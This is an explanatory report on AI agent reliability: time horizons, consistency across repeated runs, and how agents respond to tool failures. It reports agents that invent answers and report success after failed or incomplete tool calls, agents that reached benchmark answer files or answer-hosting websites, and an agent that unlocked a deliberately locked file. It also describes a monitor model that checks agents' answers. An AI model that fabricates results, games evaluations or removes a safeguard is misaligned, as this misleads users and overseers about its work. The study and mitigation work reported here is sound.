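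The result depends on several assumptions that cannot be verified from the data and, in the newer suite, on how METR obtained the human times. It may also mean only that human time is a loose measure of difficulty for agents. Zhao suggests settling the question with experiments that observe the same task at several lengths.

The choice of curve matters a great deal to anyone who needs very high reliability. For Claude Opus 4.6, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while extending METR's fitted curve gives about 20 seconds. Ord notes that METR's type of curve and Hamilton's also differ by a factor of 20 at this level, and that it isn't possible to tell from the data which is right. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

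### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the tasks that the company's researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, the success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

These rates also fall more slowly with length than a constant failure rate would imply. If the typical tasks in the two groups take three and six hours, a constant failure rate would make success on the longer ones the square of success on the shorter ones, or about 21% in October, but the actual figure was 35%. Researchers may hand over a long task only when it looks suitable for an agent, which would produce the same pattern.

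The kind of work matters at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives a broader breakdown for August to October, with success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A training run can take hours to monitor, but much of the work is probably the same simple check repeated, so this kind of long task may be easier than a short piece of unfamiliar engineering.

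OpenAI acknowledges that some of the improvement since March may come from researchers delegating different tasks, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The rates also exclude tasks that an agent completes with a little help. In its previous report, in September, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention, according to Spider's Web's *Wyrabia trzy dniówki w osiem godzin. Oto nowy zautomatyzowany stażysta OpenAI* (2026). A user who stays available to answer questions or correct mistakes can therefore expect more finished work than the October figures suggest.

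### Do benchmarks overstate what agents can do?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks and forecasts greatly exaggerate how much real work agents can do. Using internal data from OpenAI and Google, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Projections from METR's data give task lengths 33 times as long as the OpenAI estimate and 41 times as long as the Google one. Naam also finds that the task length for 80% success at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

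The factor of 33 compares real work with Naam's projection for newer models, which is based on their scores on a general index of AI capability. The longest 80% horizon METR measured in the October data was 3.1 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, about 12 times as long as 16 minutes. This comparison is also imperfect, because Mythos Preview comes from another company and OpenAI's researchers probably had stronger models by October. But it shows that much of the gap comes from the projection.

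Some of the rest of the gap may come from whose work is timed. METR times skilled people who are new to the problem, so it compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the code could finish much sooner. Naam accepts that this difference may be as large as tenfold, which would account for most of a 12-fold gap but not a 33-fold one.

METR's tasks are also unusually clear, because they are self-contained and software can check the answers. By contrast, a researcher's request may depend on last week's conversation, and the researcher may reject code that passes every test. In follow-up work, METR found that agents' success dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. This supports Naam's view that a benchmark horizon is a poor guide to how much usable work an agent will deliver, though it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

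Naam's claim about slow growth is harder to assess, because the tasks researchers delegate can change. Success rates will rise faster than an agent's ability if researchers learn which jobs suit it, and more slowly if they give better agents harder jobs of the same length. METR avoids this problem by giving different models the same tasks.

An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to requests that no agent could fulfil. If 15% of requests are impossible or too vague, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon could then stay short even while the agent improved quickly on long tasks. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, but the corrected horizon depends on the true share of such requests.

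## Does an agent that succeeds once succeed again?

An average success rate, such as the ones behind METR's time horizons, doesn't show whether an agent that finishes a task today would finish the same task tomorrow. A language model's output is usually partly random, so two runs of the same task can diverge at the first tool call. Reducing the randomness makes runs more alike, but tiny rounding differences on busy servers can still change the output.

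An agent's pass@k is the probability that it succeeds at least once in k attempts at a task, and its pass^k is the probability that it succeeds in all k. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k along with a test of customer-service agents. GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

If p is the agent's chance of success at a task and the attempts are independent, then:

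```
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
pass^k = p^k
```

Suppose two agents each succeed 50% of the time. One solves the same half of the tasks every time, while the other has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 50% | 50% |
| pass@8 | 50% | 99.6% |
| pass^8 | 50% | 0.4% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0 |

The score in the last row is (2p − 1)² averaged over all tasks. The steady agent scores 1 because its p is always 1 or 0, while the erratic agent scores 0 because its p is 0.5. An agent that fails every time therefore scores as high as one that succeeds every time.

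Retrying helps an erratic agent, which may fail a task once and complete it the next time, as long as a person or program can recognise a good result and the failed attempts do no harm. Retrying doesn't help a steady agent, which fails the same tasks every time, but users can learn which tasks not to give it.

### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

Researchers can only estimate an agent's true p from a limited number of runs. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that pass^k must be calculated for each task and then averaged. Raising the overall average of 50% to the eighth power gives 0.4% for both agents, which is far too low for the steady one.

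For a task with c successes in N runs, the standard estimates are:

```
pass@k ≈ 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)
pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(N, k)
```

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, there are C(8, 2) = 28 possible pairs of runs, and both runs succeed in C(6, 2) = 15 of them. The estimate of pass^2, the chance that two runs both succeed, is therefore 15/28, or about 54%.

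Running each task more times does not make up for testing too few tasks. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu found a standard error of 7.3 percentage points for the average success rate on tasks of that kind. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have given 2.5 points, making the result look almost three times as precise as it is.

### Steady and erratic agents in practice

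Real models can differ almost as much as the two invented agents. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. A language model played the customer or employee. Software compared the company's records with the correct result, so any unneeded change counted as a failure.

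| Model | Average success | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Tasks solved in some runs | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 70 | 215 | 222 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, a Chinese open-weight model, have nearly the same average success rate. But GPT-6 Astra solved 46% of the tasks in all 20 runs, and Kimi-K3 only 13%. Kimi-K3 solved more tasks at least once, 94% compared with 71%. Li and colleagues report somewhat higher values for pass^20, 46.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.6% for Kimi-K3, because they raise each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task solved in 19 of 20 runs then counts as 0.36 of a success instead of 0.

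Some of the inconsistency may not come from the agents. A run that crashed because of a system error counted as a failure, and the simulated user sometimes made things up. In a separate audit, language-model judges flagged unsupported claims in 10% of the simulated user's follow-up messages to GPT-5.4 and 2% of those to Claude Opus 5. Human reviewers agreed with the judges much less often when the judges flagged a problem than when they found none.

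In smaller tests, too, agents solve many tasks only some of the time. *Bank-World* (2026) ran 25 banking tasks eight times each. In one of its settings, a Gemini model solved 19 tasks at least once but none of them every time, while a Claude Opus model solved six every time. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but passed only 12 of those every time.

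Training can make an agent more reliable without teaching it to solve many new tasks. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, with rewards for completing this kind of office work, which raised its average success rate from 51.7% to 60.8%. When Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions, the difference in pass@5 (the chance of at least one success in five attempts) was no longer statistically significant, and pass@20 was almost the same. Estimated pass^k (the chance that all k attempts succeed) rose, so the model mostly became more reliable at tasks it could already solve. Despite the higher average, the observed success rate fell on 28 of 104 bank-support tasks, while it rose on 69.

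### The Princeton reliability study

Succeeding repeatedly under identical conditions is only part of what people mean by reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to divide it into four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use similar actions and cost similar amounts.
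- Robustness is how much of its normal accuracy an agent keeps when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user words the request differently.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds (calibration) and is higher for its successes than for its failures (discrimination).
- Safety is how often the agent breaks rules, such as those on refunds, and how serious the violations are.

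The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. Safety stays separate because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The Princeton researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files or running code, and an answer has to match the correct one. People typically get more than 90% right. In the other benchmark, the airline part of τ-bench, an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated customer under the airline's rules. A check of the final database decides whether the agent succeeded. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24.

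Each agent ran every task five times. It was also given five rewordings of each request, which GPT-4o wrote with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Agents had to handle altered data formats too, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". In another set of runs, software injected faults such as timeouts into 20% of calls. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

Five runs is a small sample for measuring consistency. The erratic agent from the earlier example would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs cannot split evenly between successes and failures, and the agent would succeed or fail every time on some tasks by luck.

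#### Reliability rose less than accuracy

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour is easier in a structured setting like τ-bench, where fewer things can go wrong.

The researchers also publish their results online in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. In late November 2026, it still listed 15 agents, the newest based on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. The tracker had no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, the two steadiest models in the office test, so the gap between accuracy and reliability may have narrowed since.

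In the tracker's summary table, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability range is narrower partly because of how the score works. The least accurate agent gets 0.80 for outcome consistency, mainly because it fails so regularly. Robustness compares an agent with its own normal accuracy, so a weak agent can score close to 1 on it.

The published version of the study also corrected two problems. The original formula for outcome consistency gave a task zero unless all five runs had the same outcome. Under the new formula, four successes in five runs score 0.36. On GAIA, the researchers found that agents could reach the correct answers in a file on the machine, and that many had gone straight to websites that host them. The researchers blocked access to both the file and the websites.

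#### Rewording a request mattered more than injected faults

All 15 agents in the tracker lost more accuracy from reworded requests than from injected faults. They kept 76% to 96% of their normal accuracy with the rewordings and 81% to 100% with the faults. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run a different web search, and later steps build on that mistake. In τ-bench, the agent has fewer possible actions, which limits the damage.

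The fault test was much milder than a 20% fault rate would imply. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. About 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would therefore reach the agent as failures. Nine in ten injected faults were also obvious, such as timeouts and error messages. The result is compatible with experiments in which agents recovered poorly from tool failures, especially silent ones.

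That test may have been too harsh, because some of the lost accuracy could come from rewordings that changed the request. GPT-4o was told to keep all the information in each request, but the automatic filter removed only stray formatting and very short texts.

#### Confidence is a poor guide to individual tasks

Calibration has improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. When a well-calibrated agent reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. But an agent that succeeds at 80% of tasks can be well calibrated just by reporting 80% every time, which doesn't help the user decide which results to check.

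Discrimination measures this second ability as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The tracker's scores range from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent has the lowest. On GAIA, discrimination has not improved noticeably, and it got worse in some recent models. On τ-bench it has generally improved, but for most models, setting aside the least confident results still worked no better than setting aside results at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

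### Same tools, different arguments

Two successful runs can also take different paths. In the Princeton study, agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order much more. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) examined individual tool calls across 1,140 runs, in which six models attempted 19 tasks ten times each. The tasks involved simulated tools such as email, calendars and contacts. The same call always returned the same result, so any differences came from the models.

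Yagubyan compared every pair of runs in which the same model attempted the same task. One score measured how closely the sequences of tools matched, and it averaged 0.87. The other measured how much the arguments given to the tools at each step overlapped, and it averaged 0.69. The scoring method accounts for part of the gap, because two runs that use different tools at the same step usually also score zero for their arguments at that step.

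When a model used nearly the same sequence of tools each time, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when the sequence varied more. Variation in the arguments passed to the tools did not predict failure, probably because many differences were trivial, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capitalization.

That result may not hold for tools that can destroy something. In the sales-chart example, whether last quarter's chart survived depended only on the file name. Yagubyan's scoring checked for the required tools, some key arguments and a complete answer, so it could easily miss this kind of damage.

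Vague requests reduced consistency. The argument score was 0.52 for deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as helping to prepare for tomorrow's meetings, and 0.72 for the rest. Yagubyan concludes that clarifying the request improves consistency more than changing the model. When runs differed, the first difference appeared in the first two steps 60% of the time, so Yagubyan suggests monitoring those steps. But even the hard tasks took only about three calls on average, so the advice may not suit runs of a hundred calls. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are also now old.

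### Will better models make reliability scores unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, which could be a reason for developers to focus only on making agents more capable. But they consider this irrelevant to current agents, partly because researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve.

The objection works only if the agent's average success rate is high enough. If that rate is a, the agent's pass^k lies between a^k and a. It equals a^k when the agent is equally likely to solve every task, and a when it always solves some tasks and never solves the others.

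| Average success | Lowest possible pass^8 | Highest possible pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| 90% | 43% | 90% |
| 99% | 92% | 99% |

At 99%, the average says nearly everything about repeated success. At 90%, it still leaves a wide range.

Some evidence suggests that better models are more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested two models on finding the causes of software failures, running each model three times on every case. The stronger model raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but it solved just 7–8% of cases in some runs and not others, compared with 32–36% for the weaker model. The stronger model mainly solved the same cases more reliably. The four most accurate agents in the Princeton tracker also have some of the highest scores for outcome consistency.

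Accuracy and consistency are only loosely linked, though. GPT-6 Astra had a lower average on office tasks than GPT-5.4, but it had far more tasks that it solved on every attempt. The Princeton study found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Accuracy on a task's original wording also cannot show how an agent will handle a different wording. The objection is probably right about the direction of progress, but a company choosing an agent today still has to run the same tasks several times.

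A second objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who asks for ideas wants different ones each time, and an agent that knows several ways to do a task may cope better when one fails. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can leave out or reweight any dimension that doesn't suit their purpose. This is reasonable for brainstorming, but when an agent can change things, different methods may have different side effects, and a user who has watched one safe run doesn't know what the next will do.

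The study acknowledges other limits. It used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and relied on a language model to judge safety. It also turned randomness off wherever a model allowed it, so agents with ordinary settings may be less consistent than the scores suggest.

### When is 90% good enough?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may make a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. A programmer who reviews each proposed change before accepting it loses some time on the one in ten that is wrong. An agent that handles 1,000 refund requests a day, with nobody checking its decisions before they take effect, would get about 100 wrong.

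Whether a company can rely on an agent that succeeds 90% of the time depends on which requests fail and how much harm the failures do. If the failures always involve refunds in foreign currencies, the company can send those requests to its staff and automate the rest. If they are scattered at random, it can't separate them out this way, and the agent's own confidence is usually too weak a signal to identify them. Misnaming a folder is a nuisance even if it happens one time in ten, while deleting a customer database may be intolerable at one time in 10,000.

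Aircraft engineers aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Such a target needs a clear definition of failure, a known range of operating conditions and a realistic picture of how people will use the system. Rabanser and colleagues point out that none of these exists yet for general-purpose agents. Their scores can help compare agents but don't give the probability that an agent will run for a month without a serious error.

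Supervision helps only if the supervisor can see what went wrong. Li and colleagues found that in 81% of 79,853 failed runs, the agent had called a tool that changes records and then ended the conversation normally. A supervisor who reads only the closing message would mistake many of these runs for successes.

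## What do agents do when a tool fails?

Some runs go wrong because a tool returns an error, nothing at all, or wrong or incomplete data. The right response depends on whether the same call would work on a second try and on whether anything shows that it failed. In the sales-chart example, the lookup of exchange rates could fail in at least four ways:

| | The agent gets an error message | The agent gets data that looks valid |
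|---|---|---|
| Trying again works | The bank's server is briefly overloaded | The server returns last year's table once, by mistake |
| Trying again doesn't work | The bank has taken the page down | The fetch tool always cuts the table off after six months |

When a request for exchange rates fails with an error message, the agent only has to decide whether to try again or look elsewhere. Without an error message, it first has to detect the failure. If it doesn't, it may convert sales figures at last year's rates and report success.

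*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark on the same two questions. The researchers made a chosen tool call fail in 400 tasks that used simulated tools for jobs such as booking travel and sending email. They counted a recovery if the agent retried successfully, found another route, or stopped when no route existed. The table gives average recovery rates for nine models, whose prompt warned them that tools might fail.

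| | Error message | Data that looks valid |
|---|---|---|
| Trying again works | 81% | 28% |
| Trying again doesn't work | 38% | 18% |

The bad data was often not very subtle. It included physically impossible values, contradictions and missing fields, which a careful reader could have caught.

### The stages of recovery

Recovery has four stages, and an agent can fail at any of them:

1. Noticing that something went wrong.
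2. Diagnosing the cause, such as an overloaded server, a wrong argument or a refused login.
3. Choosing what to do: retry, correct the call, switch to another tool, replan, ask the user or stop.
4. Reporting honestly what happened and what is missing.

A benchmark that counts only finished tasks gives the same score to an agent that stops and explains the problem as to one that makes up an answer, although the made-up answer is much worse for the user.

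### Accepting bad data

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, separated those two outcomes. They gave agents real files, databases, a restricted command line and a local web server, so a locked file produced a genuine operating system error. The shortest solution to each of the 30 tasks took two to seven tool calls, and every task had another route to the answer.

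Software then made one chosen call fail in one of nine ways. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases had a 50% chance of clearing up on a retry, and the other six faults never cleared up. Four agents made 2,100 runs with a planned fault, but in 118 of them the agent never made the call that would trigger it. Claude Opus 5.5, which was not one of the agents, compared each final answer with the correct one.

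| Agent | Correct | Honest failure | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4. But when it failed, it gave an invented answer about half the time, compared with about a sixth of the time for DeepSeek-V4. Invented answers here include any wrong or unsupported value that the agent stated as fact, so some may be ordinary mistakes.

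The kind of fault made a large difference too:

| Fault | Correct | Honest failure | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |
| Garbled data | 55.6% | 28.1% | 16.4% |
| Access to a file refused | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 27.8% | 13.9% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 53.4% | 13.2% |
| Program ends with an error | 55.6% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
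| Item not found | 58.6% | 30.3% | 11.1% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 38.6% | 6.1% |

In one run, the agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. The software tried to make data incomplete in this way in 307 runs, but in 84 of them the call had returned nothing it could degrade. The rate of invented answers when data really was incomplete is therefore probably above 38%.

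To check that the returned data itself led agents to invent answers, Kaynar and colleagues made the same call fail at the same point and varied only what it returned. Agents invented an answer in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, 19.8% after a valid but empty result, and 16.0% after a plain refusal.

The evidence suggests that agents given incomplete or garbled data tend to accept it immediately and build their answers on it, rather than inventing answers as a last resort after many failed retries. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion. In 91% of runs with such data, the agent repeated the call at most once. In PlanBench-XL, GPT-5.4 showed the same weakness when it passed nonsense values on to later calls.

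Written reasoning gives the agent a chance to catch the problem. When agents had to act without it, the share of correct answers stayed the same, but invented answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%.

Visible failures sometimes do more damage than silent ones. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted faults in customer-service tasks. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, passed 6% to 15% of runs with visible errors, depending on the type of error, but 21% to 34% of runs with silently altered data. In this test, a visible error prevented the action, while a silent fault changed only the reply, so a refund could go through correctly even if the agent received a garbled confirmation. Silent faults are most dangerous when the agent needs the returned data for its answer or its next step.

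### Checking the answer before the user sees it

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor, a second model that watches the agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was stronger than any of the four agents. Once an error had appeared, the monitor reviewed each further step. It could send the agent up to five corrections per run, such as advice to stop repeating a call that could not succeed.

The monitor also checked the final answer, mostly with ordinary code:

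- If none of the main values in the answer appeared in any tool's output, it rejected the answer.
- If the answer contained no value to check, it asked the agent to restate the result.
- If the task called for a sum, an average or a count, it recalculated the figure from the rows the agent had received. It did this before rejecting anything, because a correct total may not appear in any tool's output.
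- If the answer passed these checks, a language model judged whether it addressed the question the user had asked.

The agent could revise a rejected answer once, so a mistaken rejection did not necessarily make the run fail. The code matters because an earlier version, which only asked a model whether the answer was invented, rejected almost as many correct answers as wrong ones. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

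With the full monitor, the share of runs with correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and the share with invented answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The two Llama agents gained most. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented fewer answers, but its share of correct answers also fell by 5.7 percentage points. Reviewing the steps also added an average of 6.4 model calls per run, in which the agent took about 11 steps.

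The monitor was weakest against the most harmful fault, incomplete data, where invented answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It stepped in only after an error, so it never acted in 224 of those 324 runs. Its recalculation could not help either, because adding up half a table correctly still gives the wrong total. Catching that mistake takes outside information, such as the number of rows the table should have.

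### Diagnosing the fault

An agent that notices a problem still has to find the cause. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,106 tasks in which the tools are faulty but the correct answer can still be found. A tool's description may be out of date, its arguments may get lost on the way, it may crash, it may return its answer in an unexpected format, or two sources may disagree. The best of the 12 models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 solved 45.3%. Models did best with unexpected formats, at 58% on average, and worst with lost arguments, at about 26%.

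The most informative experiment used 200 of these tasks and five models. With working tools, the models solved roughly 35 to 50 percentage points more of the tasks. Tian and colleagues then gave the models two kinds of help with the tasks they had failed:

| Help after a failure | Gain in tasks solved |
|---|---|
| A short explanation of what was wrong with the tools | 25.5 to 35.5 points |
| Ten more rounds, with no explanation | 3.5 to 11.5 points |

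GPT-5.4-Mini reached 84.0% with the explanation and 52.0% with the extra rounds. Tian and colleagues conclude that agents struggle mainly to diagnose failures rather than to recover from them, since most could finish the task once they knew what was wrong.

That conclusion needs some qualification. An explanation can reveal the fix as well as the cause, since anyone told that a tool now reports cents instead of dollars knows to convert the amounts. Both kinds of help also required someone to know that the agent had failed, and a user who receives a plausible wrong answer doesn't know that. Still, the gap between the two kinds of help is far too large for extra computation to explain.

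Without help, agents called the same tool again after the first failed call in 44% to 76% of runs, depending on the model, and gave up immediately in less than 12%. How often an agent retried was only weakly related to whether it succeeded. In nearly half of all failed runs, the agent kept making many tool calls without recovering.

Even a general warning in the prompt can help agents handle bad data from tools. On ToolMaze, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when the tools worked but about 6% when they returned bad data without an error. When the prompt warned of possible failures and advised checking whether results made sense, it completed 28% of tasks if a retry could fix the problem and 25% if it couldn't. With the same warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 7% to 43% if a retry could fix the problem and from 9% to 34% if it couldn't. Both models could catch many of the errors but rarely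 looked for them without the warning.

### Retry, switch or stop

Chen and colleagues tested agents in three situations. In the first, the original tool still works and the agent only has to persist. In the second, one tool stays blocked for the whole run and the agent has to switch to an equivalent. In the third, every route is blocked, so the agent should stop and hand the problem to a person. Each call to an unblocked tool also had a 40% chance of failing at random, with at most five such failures in a run.

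Chen and colleagues compared seven open-weight models on ten sets of tasks, with and without faults. Faults lowered performance in 69 of the 70 comparisons, by as much as 46.7 percentage points. These scores cover only retrying and switching, because the underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping when a task is impossible. They included impossible tasks in training but could not measure whether the agents had learned to stop.

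Chen and colleagues found that a written recovery guide helped an agent more than training did. The guide listed which tools could replace which, when to retry, and how often runs had recovered from each kind of error. On held-out retail tasks with faults, it raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 20.1% to 36.9%. Training the model with the guide and then testing it without the guide gave 26.4%. Using the guide in both training and testing gave 40.8%, still well below the untrained model's 64.3% without faults. In a separate comparison, standard training that never used the guide brought no real improvement. The guide also updated itself after each task based on whether the benchmark counted the run as a success, a clear signal that agents in real use rarely get.

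How an agent responds to an error also depends on how the error reaches the model. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on errors that called for a retry, a corrected call or a stop. When the harness left the error message inside the tool's result, as it normally does, five of the first six models tested repeated a call after a temporary failure in at most 37% of cases. When the harness removed the failed call from the record and restated the error in a note next to the user's request, the same five almost always responded correctly.

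Removing the failed call could backfire, though. The table shows how often Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after an error it couldn't fix.

| What the model reads | Stops correctly |
|---|---|
| The original record, with no note | 95% |
| A note with advice, and the failed call removed | 2% |
| The same note in a new message, and the failed call kept | 100% |

Woo and colleagues therefore kept the failed call and added the note as a new message. On ToolMaze's visible errors, this method raised success rates by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones. On another benchmark, which mixes visible and silent failures, the method made no measurable difference.

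The note contained instructions for the model, so the study measures how well models follow advice rather than how well they diagnose errors. Fixed rules in the software made the diagnosis, and they produced the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's visible errors and no advice for most of the rest. A version supplied with the exact fault type scored another 17 to 19 points higher. This supports Tian and colleagues' finding that agents perform much better with information about what is wrong.

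Having an agent reflect on its failures is a poor substitute for that knowledge. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) compared plain ReAct with Reflexion, in which the agent also reviews its failures in writing and adjusts its approach. ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 visible faults (81%) and Reflexion agents from 35 of 52 (67%). With so few faults, the gap could be due to chance, and the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are now old. But the result gives no reason to expect reflection to help, and the Reflexion agents also made more extra calls after each fault.

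Ordinary software can make some of these choices without a model. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) describes a program that keeps a map of tools and their substitutes. When a tool fails, the program marks it as unavailable and calculates the cheapest remaining route, which might mean sending a text message instead of an email. It calls the model only when no route is left. In 19 test scenarios, the program matched the correctness of a ReAct agent while making 9 model calls, compared with the agent's 123.

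The program can react only to failures it detects, so a truncated table would go unnoticed. It can use only the substitutes a developer has listed, which makes it less flexible than a model but also prevents improvised workarounds, such as uploading the sales figures to a charting website.

Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing the access settings of a locked file. When they lifted this restriction in one test, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers on the locked-file tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. They counted unlocking the file as a successful repair. On a real computer, the restriction can be useful because someone may have locked the file on purpose, and unlocking it would then remove a safeguard.

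### When a retry does harm

A retry is safe only if repeating the action does no damage. If an agent sends a payment and the connection times out, the payment may have failed, or it may have gone through and only the confirmation was lost. Woo and colleagues point out that a timeout alone doesn't show which happened, so a second attempt could pay twice. The reply can also just be slow. The test software in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), for example, stops waiting after 60 seconds, so a reply that takes longer can look the same as a lost one.

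*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) separately measures whether the system reaches the correct final state without human help after a restart, and whether the action takes effect exactly once. Some services are idempotent, which means that sending the same request twice has the same effect as sending it once. With any other service, the agent should find out whether the first request, such as a payment, went through before it tries again.

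Most of the results above don't cover the risk of duplicated actions. Woo and colleagues, for instance, did not measure them, although they used a note to tell the model to repeat a call after a temporary failure. They recommend limiting that advice to calls that only read data or are known to be safe to repeat.

### Reporting what went wrong

When an agent can't finish a task, the user needs to know what is missing. Kaynar and colleagues gave agents a short instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Invented answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7% of runs, with almost no loss of correct ones. The effect depended on whether the agent had seen an error. When access to files was refused, invented answers fell from 15% to 6%. When data was incomplete, they went from 38% to 40%, because an agent that believes it has the whole table sees nothing missing to report.

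Woo and colleagues saw agents invent results even after a clear refusal. In a small experiment, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that denied it access, write the results to a file and run some tests. With Qwen3-8B, the agent reported the problem in 67% of runs but wrote a results file, which it must have made up, in 33%. With Qwen3-32B, each happened in 50% of runs. When the software added its note about the error, the agent reported the refusal in all 12 runs and never wrote a file. Each model had only six tasks, so the percentages are rough, but adding the note is easy enough to be worth trying.

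### Why did faults barely matter in the Princeton study?

The small effect of injected faults that Rabanser and colleagues measured seems to contradict the experiments above, but the studies tested very different conditions.

| Study | Are the faults visible? | Can a retry work? | Newest models tested | Result with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | Nine in ten are | Usually, and the software retries by itself | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81–100% of normal accuracy |
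| Kaynar and colleagues | Seven of nine types are | Half the time for three types, never for six | DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% correct on average |
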